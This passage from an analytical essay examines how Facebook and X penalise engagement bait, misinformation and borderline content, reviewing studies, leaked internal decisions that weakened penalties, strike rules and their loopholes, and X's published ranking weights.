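Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, tried to measure how the engagement-bait penalty affected publishers. They used data from comScore, which tracks the browsing of over 2 million people in the US, to count visits to 136 news sites from links on Facebook and on Twitter. Twitter had not changed its algorithm, so its referrals served as a control for ordinary changes in news traffic. Chiou and Tucker give the period as August 2017 to March 2018, but their 1,632 observations match 136 sites and two platforms over only six months, October to March.

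Their method compares two ratios:

(Facebook referrals after ÷ before) / (Twitter referrals after ÷ before) = exp(β)

They estimate β at −0.149, and exp(−0.149) is 0.86, so if a site's Twitter referrals stayed level, its Facebook referrals fell by 14%. They also print a figure of 24%, which is an arithmetic error. The table gives their main estimates, with the other coefficients converted in the same way.

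| Comparison | β (standard error) | Change | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals after the engagement-bait penalty | −0.149 (0.084) | −14% | 10% level only |
| Further change after Facebook favoured friends' posts | −0.041 (0.086) | −4% | none |
| Youngest quarter of sites, relative to the oldest, after the penalty | −0.488 (0.195) | −39% | 5% level |
| False test: November against October | −0.217 (0.142) | −20% | none |
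| Logoffs after the penalty | −0.219 (0.037) | −20% | 1% level |

The estimated 14% fall is imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval running from a fall of 27% to a rise of 1.5%. The estimate for the later change in favour of friends' posts is no more precise. That effect looks small, which surprised Chiou and Tucker because publishers had feared that change more, but the interval includes a fall of 19%.

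Chiou and Tucker's placebo test is more worrying. They pretended that the penalty had arrived in November, to check whether Facebook referrals were already declining. The result was not significant, which reassured them, but the estimated fall was larger than the effect they attribute to the real penalty. If both calculations use the same set-up, most of the 14% fall had already happened by November, and referrals in December and January averaged only about 4% below the November level. Chiou and Tucker write that their results hold up without October, but they give no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

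The loss was concentrated in the youngest quarter of sites. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites used engagement bait more because they lacked loyal readers. This is plausible, but they did not examine any posts, so they do not know which sites used it. Their sample consists largely of established names such as CNN and the New York Times, which are unlikely to have depended on engagement bait. Newer sites also already drew more of their traffic from Facebook, relative to Twitter, so some other change in the feed could have hit them harder.

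Chiou and Tucker's estimate of the fall in logoffs, which they read as a sign that people enjoyed Facebook more, rests on 12 observations from two platforms over six months. It fits about nine coefficients to those 12 numbers, so its apparent precision means little. They also counted logoffs rather than the share of visits that ended in one, and the count would fall if people visited less.

### Did the sites improve or avoid the detector?

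Chiou and Tucker then split the sites by how well they were set up to attract visitors from search engines, which they take as a sign of technical skill. Among the more skilled half, Facebook referrals dipped relative to Twitter referrals in December and returned to their earlier level in January. The less skilled half showed no such recovery. Chiou and Tucker base this comparison on one pair of charts and report no test of whether the two halves differed.

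The timing also fits poorly with a response to the penalty. Referrals dipped in December, but Facebook didn't announce the penalty until the 18th, when more than half the month had passed. It introduced the stricter demotion of Pages over the following weeks, when the skilled sites were supposedly recovering. Ordinary monthly variation explains this pattern at least as well as any response to the penalty.

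If the recovery was real, Chiou and Tucker offer two explanations for it: the sites replaced engagement bait with something else that worked equally well, or they found new ways to game the algorithm. The speed of the recovery does not favour either one, because deleting "LIKE this" takes no longer than disguising it. A site that only deleted the request would have escaped the penalty but lost the likes the request brought in. To regain its earlier traffic, it would have needed another source of engagement, which could have been better stories or a form of bait that the detector missed. Skill at search optimisation makes the second explanation a little more likely, because it is skill at pleasing a ranking system, but it may also just indicate a well-run site.

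Researchers could use the text of the posts to largely determine whether sites improved or learned to avoid the detector. They could ask people to label each site's posts from before and after the penalty, without telling them the dates, and compare the labels with the detector's output. Both would show less bait if the sites had improved, but if they had learned to avoid the detector, it would flag less bait while the human labels stayed about the same. Facebook could run a similar check by applying a later version of its detector to the posts that the first version had passed.

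Facebook's gradual rollout offers another test. The penalty covered English posts from December 2017, Portuguese from 4 April 2018, Hindi from 26 April and Polish from 25 June. At each step, researchers could compare publishers in the newly added language with publishers in a language not yet covered, so that the result would not depend on December 2017 alone. They could also count requests for likes in the comments under English posts between December 2017 and November 2018, when the detector did not yet cover comments. If those requests increased as requests in the posts themselves disappeared, that would be strong evidence that publishers were avoiding the penalty.

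## Facebook's strikes for repeated misinformation

Facebook did not say how many engagement bait offences triggered its stricter demotion of a Page, but a threshold for misinformation is publicly known. In late 2016, Facebook launched a programme in which independent fact-checkers rate posts. When they rate a post false, Facebook lowers it in the feed and records a strike against the account that shared it. In 2020, NBC Bay Area reported that two strikes in 90 days made an account a "repeat offender". Facebook could then reduce the distribution of everything the account posted and temporarily stop it from advertising.

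Facebook applied the rule to Pages and websites before extending it to groups, a change it announced in September 2020. Meta's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* added individual accounts in May 2021. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2024), the account-wide penalty lasts 90 days, and if the account keeps sharing misinformation, its posts rank even lower. A "partly false" rating can lower the post's ranking, but only "false" and "altered" ratings count towards the account-wide penalty. A producer can therefore repeat a claim without risking that penalty by mixing in enough truth to have it rated "partly false".

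### The cost of a second strike

Because the account-wide penalty also covers harmless posts, a second strike can reduce a Page's engagement far more than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Page publishes ten posts a day, each post gets 100 engagements (likes, comments and shares), and a demotion halves that number. The Page loses 50 engagements on its first false post. If it publishes a second one a month later, it loses half its engagement over the next 90 days, or 45,000.

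The two posts may be equally harmful, but the second draws a penalty 900 times as large. Nearly all of the deterrent effect is therefore on producers who have one strike and could still avoid another. Those who rarely post anything false face little more than the single-post penalty, and those already under the account-wide penalty would lose less from another strike.

### Measured effects on groups and websites

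Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, tested whether Facebook enforced the rule. They could not see how many people viewed a post, so they counted reactions, comments and shares. For groups, they searched for posts in which administrators shared Facebook's notice that their group's distribution was reduced. They found 100, nearly all dated after 23 February 2021, which suggests that large-scale enforcement began five months after the announcement.

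The researchers also inferred penalties from fact-checks, treating an account as a repeat offender whenever it had shared two or more false links in the previous 90 days. The table gives the median change in engagement per post or article.

| Sample | Comparison | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| 81 groups that announced the penalty | 30 days after the notice against 30 days before | −16% |
| 138 groups identified from fact-checks | Repeat-offender periods against other periods | −31% |
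| 275 websites, from Facebook's data on widely shared links | Same | −41% |
| 168 further websites, mostly with smaller audiences | Same | −47% |

All four changes were statistically significant. Engagement could also have fallen for other reasons. A site that publishes more articles in some months will probably collect more false ratings in those months, and its readers' attention will be spread over more articles. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent makes this explanation less likely. It found that Pages temporarily lost about half their engagement per post after sharing misinformation twice, but that groups, which the rule did not yet cover, showed no such drop in 2019–2020. The true effect may be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers lacked some of Facebook's fact-checks and must have put some penalised periods in the wrong category. (Vincent heads Science Feedback,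 a fact-checking organisation that supplied some of the data and has Facebook as a customer.)

The penalty did not clearly change what groups posted. Among the 81 groups that announced it, the median number of posts per day fell from 14.4 to 11.9, but the change was not significant at the 5% level. The median share of links to low-credibility websites was 10% both before and after. This share is a coarse measure, since a group could stop sharing false stories and still link to the same sites.

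Total engagement did not fall in the long run either. For groups, it showed no trend during 2021. For websites, it rose until mid-2020 and then declined, but shares of the same sites followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no fact-checking partnership. Keeping a steady fraction of sites under penalty would lower their total engagement without necessarily making it trend downwards, so the lack of a long-run fall is limited evidence that the penalties failed. The flat total for groups is stronger evidence because enforcement began during 2021, though only about two months of data came before it.

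### Ways to get rid of a strike

Facebook's notice told group administrators that they could delete false information to help restore their group's distribution. According to Vincent and colleagues, deletion was enough to cancel the strike. For Pages and websites, however, Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* quotes Facebook as saying that deletion "will not eliminate the strike against the Page or domain".

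A strike no longer counted if the page or website added a correction and the fact-checker accepted it and changed the rating. Instagram states the same rule. By the time the rating changed, the false version might already have reached most of its audience. Any producer could also wait for the strike to expire. Facebook staff removed strikes for some producers. Techdirt's *Yes, Facebook Treats Trump Fans Differently* (2020) recounts that they did this for PragerU, a conservative media organisation, but left the fact-check label on its posts.

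Producers could also avoid getting strikes. Vincent told Rappler in 2022 that many groups had learned not to say outright that vaccines would kill children, and instead said that somebody had died after taking a vaccine. Or a producer could switch to an account with no strikes, much as some websites use another site's reputation to rank higher on Google.

Vincent, Théro and Shabayek show that producers could delete posts, correct them or wait, but not how often they did so to escape a penalty. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on deletion. It compares stories that the news agency AFP fact-checked with similar ones that its staff proposed but did not check. Publishing a fact-check more than doubled the deletion of posts about the story. Some users may have deleted posts to protect their accounts, and others out of embarrassment. Users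 whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation later, which suggests that many were not deleting posts just to clear their records.

Persistent offenders seem to behave differently. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organisation, had checked at least ten times. The most fact-checked page had made no correction after 424 of its 464 fact-checks, yet Meta invited it to join a programme that pays for content. Of the accounts that Meta had barred from earning money, 84% regained access, and Meta lifted over half of the restrictions within a month. Several accounts regained access while their posts were still rated false. These figures concern payments rather than ranking, and Meta may have removed some ratings itself. But a producer that can recover its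 income without correcting its posts has little reason to correct them.

### A producer who spaces false items

A producer could publish four false items a year, one every 91 days, and otherwise post harmless material. Even if fact-checkers caught each false item on the day it appeared, each strike would expire just before the next arrived, so the producer would never have two at once and would avoid the account-wide penalty.

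Vincent and colleagues propose that a strike removed by deletion or correction should still count as half a strike. This would not affect our producer, who leaves every item up. They also propose extending the window to 180 days. The item from day 0 would then still count when the producer posted the next one on day 91, and from then on the producer would hold two strikes for 89 days out of every 91. The producer could avoid this by waiting 181 days between items, which would halve the number of false items to two a year.

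The half-strike targets a producer who removes each item as soon as fact-checkers rate it. Under the existing rule, the producer can do this indefinitely without ever holding more than one strike. With half-strikes, two removed items add up to one strike, and a third item would bring the total to two before the producer could delete it. The table shows roughly how many false items a producer could publish each year without reaching two strikes.

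| Rule | Items left up | Items removed or corrected once rated |
|---|---|---|
| Two strikes in 90 days | 4 | no limit |
| The same, with half-strikes | 4 | 8 |
| Two strikes in 180 days | 2 | no limit |
| The same, with half-strikes | 2 | 4 |

The two changes work best together because each closes a gap that the other leaves open. What To Fix would go further and count corrected ratings in full, ignoring only those that a producer successfully disputes. That would remove the advantage of correcting, but it would also remove much of the reason to correct an honest mistake, whereas a half-strike would keep some of that reason.

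Vincent, Théro and Shabayek also suggest extending the rule to 2n strikes in 180n days, so that four strikes in 360 days would trigger a penalty, as two in 180 days already do. This would not penalise any additional accounts, because an account with four strikes in 360 days must have at least two in the same half of that period, and so has already broken the 180-day rule. The longer windows would keep heavy offenders under penalty for longer, with each further pair of strikes adding 180 days. Vincent told Rappler that some actors had published more than 100 false items in two years. Applied without a limit, the formula would penalise an account with 100 strikes for almost 25 years. Its owner would gain little by reforming and would have a strong incentive to open a new account.

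Spacing is harder in practice than in this example because producers don't control when fact-checkers rate their items. Two items published 91 days apart could be rated 80 days apart. But fact-checkers also miss many false items, which then earn no strikes. Vincent and colleagues' samples can't be used to determine whether anyone used this tactic, because the selection excluded any producer who spaced its items successfully. Each of the 138 groups had shared at least 20 different false links in under a year, and websites were included only if they had two false articles within 90 days.

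### Removing vaccine misinformation

Facebook treated false claims about vaccines more severely. In December 2020 it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly posted them, and in February 2021 it extended this policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) used a year of data to forecast activity in 206 antivaccine pages and groups, then compared the forecasts with what happened up to February 2022. Pages and groups in favour of vaccines served as a comparison.

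By the end, Facebook had removed 37 of 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of 92 antivaccine groups. Posts fell to 49% of the forecast in pages and 32% in groups. But engagement in groups was 33% above the forecast, so the average group post drew about four times as much engagement as the earlier trend implied. In contrast, Vincent and colleagues found that under demotion, engagement per post fell and the number of posts did not clearly change.

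The study found no significant change in engagement with pages, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction, with a 95% interval from a 72% fall to a 90% rise. The rise in groups was not significantly different from the change in provaccine groups, of which there were only eight. COVID-19 vaccines also became available in December 2020, just as the policy began. Interest in vaccines would surely have grown anyway, so engagement might have been even higher without the removals.

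The evidence that content moved elsewhere is somewhat better. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, platforms with looser rules, became about three times as common in antivaccine pages and groups. YouTube and Twitter were also removing COVID-19 misinformation during this period, so Facebook's policy was not the only cause. Broniatowski and colleagues simulated the removals, and the simulation fitted the data best when they assumed that audiences moved to the remaining pages and groups instead of losing interest. They argue that Facebook's design makes this easy because Pages link to one another and can run groups, whose members spread the same material. Their study mainly concerns removal, so it does not show that demotion would have the same result.

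Meta has since withdrawn some of these measures. It stopped demoting borderline vaccine content in June 2023. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* reported that Children's Health Defense was back on Facebook and Instagram.

### The end of the penalty in the United States

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the US. It also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to the newsletter Platformer, as quoted by Crooks and Liars (2025). The US programme closed on 7 April. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025), updated the same day, Meta would no longer demote fact-checked content for people in the US or give strikes to US-based accounts for sharing it, though it might still demote certain hoaxes, such as commercial ones. The 90-day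 penalties remained elsewhere, but Meta changed the wording from "we apply penalties" in the 2024 text to "we may apply penalties".

The replacement in the US is Community Notes, which lets users write corrections that appear on posts. What To Fix reports that, according to Meta, these notes carry no penalties. A note may change what readers believe, but it does not lower the post's ranking score or add to the account's record.

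Meta has kept both fact-checking and Community Notes running, in different countries. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many contracts with fact-checkers outside the US until the end of the year, often for much less money. In September Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes.

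The notes cover few of the posts that professionals would have flagged. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old US programme did, and that its notes are newer than X's. The low coverage and the higher daily total could both be true if users mostly correct different posts from the ones professionals check.

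None of these figures measures how much further false posts spread in the US now that Meta has stopped demoting them. The closest estimate is from Cage and colleagues, who found that AFP's French fact-checks reduced the circulation of false stories on Facebook by about 8%. That estimate includes the effects of warning labels and of users deleting their own posts, so the effect of demotion alone could be smaller. It also measures the spread of individual stories, not what repeat offenders in the US gained when Meta stopped giving them strikes.

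## How strong Facebook let its penalties be

Facebook had publicly said that clickbait, engagement bait and false claims were bad. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg proposed a penalty on a vaguer class, "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking Facebook's rules but doesn't. The penalty could only work if it was strong enough to change what producers made. Leaked documents and staff accounts give some idea of how Facebook chose the strength of its penalties between 2017 and 2020.

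### The proposal on borderline content

Zuckerberg made the proposal in a long public note, reproduced in *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), an email from Facebook's Amsterdam office. He wrote that wherever Facebook draws the limit of what it allows, people engage more with posts that come near it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook had seen this with sexually suggestive photos and with offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. This gave producers a reason to go as close to the limit as they could. Zuckerberg wanted to remove that reason by reducing distribution as content became more sensational.

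He considered a stricter limit but thought it would leave the incentive in place, because engagement would also rise as posts approached the new limit. That may be true, but a stricter limit would still make the most provocative permitted posts milder. The drawback is that Facebook would have to delete posts it had previously allowed.

An invented example shows how much depends on the strength of the penalty. Let x be a post's closeness to the limit, from 0 (nowhere near) to 1 (at the limit). Suppose engagement is 1 + 2x, so a post at the limit gets three times as much as a mild one, and the platform multiplies it by 1 − px, where p is the strength of the penalty. The score is then

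S = (1 + 2x)(1 − px)

The slope of S is 2 − p − 4px. Setting it to zero gives the producer's best choice, x = (2 − p)/(4p), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Strength p | Producer's best x | Score at best x | Score at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0 |

Up to p = 0.4, the penalty reduces the producer's score but doesn't change the best choice, which is still to post at the limit. At p = 0.5, the best choice is 0.75, but moving there from the limit raises the score by only 4%, so many producers might not bother. Even at p = 1, when a post at the limit gets no distribution, a slightly provocative post scores higher than a mild one.

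To remove the incentive completely, the platform would have to penalise even mild provocation quite heavily. A post at x = 0.1 gets 1.2 times the engagement of a post at zero, so the penalty must take away at least a sixth of its score to stop the producer gaining from the provocation. Detectors are probably least reliable for such posts, which makes the full version of Zuckerberg's proposal harder to carry out than it sounds.

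Facebook never published the curve it used. Meta's guidelines, as updated in July 2025, describe a more personal approach that makes borderline content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". In the example, suppose a share s of the audience gets the full penalty (p = 1) and everyone else gets none. If both groups would otherwise engage equally, the average multiplier is 1 − sx, so s takes the place of p. A producer would still do best at the limit unless more than 40% of the audience preferred not to see such posts. This approach respects users' choices, but it puts much less pressure on producers than Zuckerberg originally wanted.

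### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tested a demotion based on users' opinions of posts, regardless of how close the posts came to breaking a rule. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how staff asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be called bad. Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

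The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but users also opened Facebook less often. Facebook counts each opening as a "session", and executives watch the number of sessions closely. An internal summary described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

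This is unusually direct evidence that a loss of engagement led to a weaker penalty. How much weaker is unknown, because neither the multipliers nor the size of the fall in sessions is public. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no authority to make decisions. Neither point contradicts the summary, which gave the staff's own reason for running a second test.

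A weak demotion applied to many posts can be a sensible choice if the detector makes many mistakes, because each mistake lowers a harmless post's ranking by less. But it may have much less effect on producers. If the demotion is too weak to change a producer's best choice, applying it to more posts won't change that choice either, as in the example when p is 0.4 or less.

### Sparing Sharing

The best-known case of Facebook weakening a penalty came earlier. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a proposal from the team of Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system and took charge of integrity work on the feed in January 2017. A user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had far more influence on the ranking than one who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan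 than average, and some were on Facebook for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

The proposal, called "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of content that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and coordinated manipulation. Producers would have found it harder to game penalties by offsetting them with engagement from a few very busy accounts.

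Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, objected that the penalty would be unfair to enthusiastic users. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The dispute went to Zuckerberg. People briefed on the meeting said he told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%.

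That left a fifth of the proposed strength. We don't know the original weight, so we can't tell whether the remaining fifth did much. But an 80% cut can matter more than it seems to. In the borderline example, cutting p from 1 to 0.2 moves the producer's best choice from 0.25 back to the limit. Sparing Sharing worked differently and may have had no threshold below which the penalty stopped affecting producers' choices. The 80% figure also comes from people's accounts of a private meeting, not from a document.

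### The condition that interactions must not suffer

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on possible fixes. Facebook had already removed downstream MSI, the extra points for expected activity along a chain of reshares, for civic and health posts. One proposal was to remove it for other posts too. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

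Zuckerberg had in effect set a limit on lost interactions and let the amount of harm vary. The memo covers only one set of proposals and does not define "material", so it doesn't prove that Facebook applied the same test everywhere, but it is consistent with the "bad for the world" decision. Facebook's internal plan for limiting reshares in countries at risk of violence also listed MSI and sessions among the measures for judging the experiment, alongside misinformation and inflammatory content.

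The condition is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's own 2018 argument. If people engage most with posts near the limit, then an effective penalty on those posts should reduce engagement. In the example, a penalty of p = 0.4 removes 40% of the score of a producer at the limit without changing the producer's best choice. Facebook as a whole would lose less, because users would see other posts instead, but those posts would usually draw less engagement. A penalty that doesn't reduce engagement might therefore be too weak to change producers' behaviour.

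The losses may shrink over time, as YouTube's did after it demoted tabloid-style videos. Zuckerberg reasoned similarly in January 2018, when he told users that he expected the change to MSI to reduce time spent on Facebook but help the business in the long term. Time spent did fall, and Facebook kept the change. So the company would accept some losses, but it was more willing to lose viewing time than comments and shares, which it had made its main goal.

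### News-quality scores after the 2020 election

Facebook could also raise a weight quickly. It gave news publishers a secret score for "news ecosystem quality", or NEQ, based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little effect on the feed. Several days after the US election of November 2020, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight. Roose and colleagues report that CNN, NPR and the New York Times became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

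Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December, Facebook confirmed that it had restored the lower weight, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

The NEQ change was one of Facebook's 63 emergency "break glass" measures. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used Meta's data on widely shared links and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. A surge of election stories could have affected the estimate. The higher NEQ weight can't explain the whole drop, since Facebook reversed the increase nearly three months before the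 drop ended. David Lazer, a political scientist who has studied the period, told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and that no one could really tell which ones mattered.

Facebook had reasons besides engagement to weaken or end such measures. A draft staff report for the January 6th Select Committee (2023), the congressional inquiry into the attack on the Capitol, found that Facebook had delayed or diluted some of the 63 measures, many of which slowed its growth. But the report attributed the company's failure to act against election conspiracy groups mainly to fear of angering Republicans, and less to the pursuit of engagement. If that is right, a penalty that fell mostly on one party's publishers could have met resistance even if it didn't reduce engagement.

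### The case for caution

Facebook had good reasons not to make every penalty as strong as its integrity staff wanted. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg admitted that human reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten for some types of content, and that content that was hard to judge the first time was often hard to judge on appeal. Those reviewers were deciding whether posts broke written rules. It is probably harder to decide how close a permitted post comes to breaking one, and legitimate speakers would lose much of their audience whenever the detector was wrong and the demotion was strong.

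People can also use strong penalties against their rivals. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that attract many hateful comments, but used it only in groups. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had worried about its effect on right-wing publishers. Rosen denied this. He said that using the detector on Pages might penalise publishers for their followers' comments, and that hostile users could reduce a Page's reach by filling it with toxic comments. The second risk is serious whatever the real motive was, because other people can trigger a penalty that depends on their behaviour.

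The political argument is more mixed. Because there were more far-right publishers and accounts than far-left ones, even a demotion of ordinary clickbait fell more heavily on conservative content. An unequal effect does not mean a detector is wrong, since one group of publishers may use more clickbait. Still, staff were making judgements about public debate, and Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up a review process for integrity changes, said it was reasonable to worry that engineers might let their politics influence the platform. The process required approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Review by other departments can catch bias, but those whose job is to protect the company's reputation have their own reasons to prefer weak penalties.

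Kaplan called some of the proposals "paternalistic", and a fall in sessions could mean that users were getting less of what they wanted. It could also mean that the feed had become less compulsive, since Facebook's research had found that people engaged more with borderline posts that they said they disliked. A better way to tell would have been to ask users in both arms of the test, several months later, how satisfied they were.

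### Would outsiders notice a weaker penalty?

A company can lower a penalty weight without changing any published rule, so it might be easier to relax a weight unnoticed than to break a stated limit. Facebook's record is a rough test of this idea.

The cut to Sparing Sharing became public only because insiders described it to reporters. Meta's guidelines list the categories it demotes but not how strong each demotion is, and officials told The Verge that revealing more about how demotions work could help people game them. A producer who knew the strength of a demotion would know how much extra engagement was needed to make up for it, though not how to fool the detector.

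Even researchers can miss the effect of a temporary change. A large experiment published in Science in 2023 compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed during the 2020 election, and found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the emergency measures overlapped with the experiment and could account for much of the difference. Meta says it was open about the measures (Courthouse News, *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*), and the press covered some of them at the time. But the timing and effect of most of the 63 measures are still not public.

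Facebook's promise about political groups is a useful comparison because it was a stated limit. In October 2020 Zuckerberg told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) tested this with a panel of more than 1,900 users who shared their feed data, and found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often were political. Facebook began investigating on 19 January 2021, the day the article appeared, and within six days an employee declared the problem "mitigated".

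The reporters could show a breach without knowing anything about Facebook's formula, because if the limit is zero, a single recommendation of a political group is enough. To detect a lower weight, they would have needed a reliable measure of how far similar posts had spread before. Very large changes can be detected. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. An 80% cut to one term among hundreds would be much harder to see.

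But a stated limit can also weaken without the public knowing. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) explains that Facebook classed a group as political only if its content from the last seven days was political, so a group that went a week without such content could be recommended again. Groups moving in and out of the political category caused almost 90% of the improper recommendations that Facebook counted, and outsiders learned of the seven-day definition only from the leak. Exposure did not fix the problem permanently. Between February and June 2021, just under a third of the panel, by then 2,315 people, again received recommendations for political groups.

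The claim therefore holds for this pair of cases, but only because the promise was public and outsiders could check it with their own data. Outsiders would find a secret limit no easier to monitor than a secret weight. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg suggested that regulators define acceptable rates for different types of harmful content. He reported that between 0.23% and 0.27% of content views in the third quarter of 2018 were of violent or graphic material that broke Facebook's rules. Even Facebook could not have known whether it was meeting a limit of 0.25%, which falls inside that range.

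## X's published weights, 2023–2026

X has published its ranking weights twice, whereas outsiders learned most of Facebook's from leaks, often years after the company had changed them. X first published its weights in spring 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called this the first publication of an engagement formula by a major social media platform. Twitter released the weights separately from its code because staff adjusted them often, and they had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote. When X released the code for its rebuilt system in January 2026, it left the weights out, and the technology site Glitchwire called the release "transparency with limits". X published the weights again on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking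 and Filtering Algorithms*.

### The formula

xAI's *x-algorithm*, the public repository for the code, describes a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, which predicts how each user will respond to each post. The ranking score is the usual weighted sum of those predictions. With some of the August 2026 weights filled in, it is

S = 0.5·P(like) + 5·P(reply) + 20·P(copied link) − 234·P(report) + …

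Reports, mutes, blocks and presses of "not interested" have negative weights. X therefore subtracts penalties from a post's score, and it measures harm by how likely the viewer is to object.

The table compares X's weights from 2023 with those from August 2026. The 2023 penalties come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The other 2023 figures come from a list that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026). The August 2026 values come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the agency Foreground Digital.

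| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Visit to the author's profile | 12 | 0 |
| Copy the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 for all negative feedback short of a report | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | same | −58.8 |
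| Block the author | same | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight on a report fell by more than a third, but X did not necessarily become more lenient. A report's weight fell from 738 to 468 times that of a like but rose from 27 to 47 times that of a reply, so a producer who relied on replies faced a stiffer penalty than before. These ratios are rough because X replaced its prediction model between the two releases, and the new model may give systematically higher or lower probabilities.

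A mute carries a larger penalty than a block. According to a code comment that Foreground Digital describes, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. A rare action needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. Blocking may also have become a weaker sign of a bad post. It no longer stops the blocked person from seeing the blocker's posts, and thezvi now blocks people far more readily for that reason.

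### What a reply can pay for

Suppose a producer rewrites a post and a viewer's chance of replying rises by one percentage point. Under the August weights, this adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 points to the score. A rise in the chance of a report cancels the gain if it reaches

0.05 / 234 ≈ 0.00021

or about 0.021 percentage points. In other words, one extra predicted report in every 4,700 viewings wipes out one extra predicted reply in every hundred.

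The rate is different for mutuals, meaning people who follow each other. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began to favour them in July 2026. X adds 15 to the reply weight for a mutual's original post, which brings it to 20. The next table shows how many extra percentage points of reply probability offset one percentage point of each kind of objection.

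| Objection | Ordinary post | Original post by a mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 46.8 | 11.7 |
| Mute | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| "Not interested" | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Block | 6.2 | 1.6 |

With the bonus, a producer needs only a quarter as many replies to offset each objection. This gives producers a reason to collect mutual follows, for example by promising to follow back anyone who follows them. Nobody appears to have measured whether producers do this.

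### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

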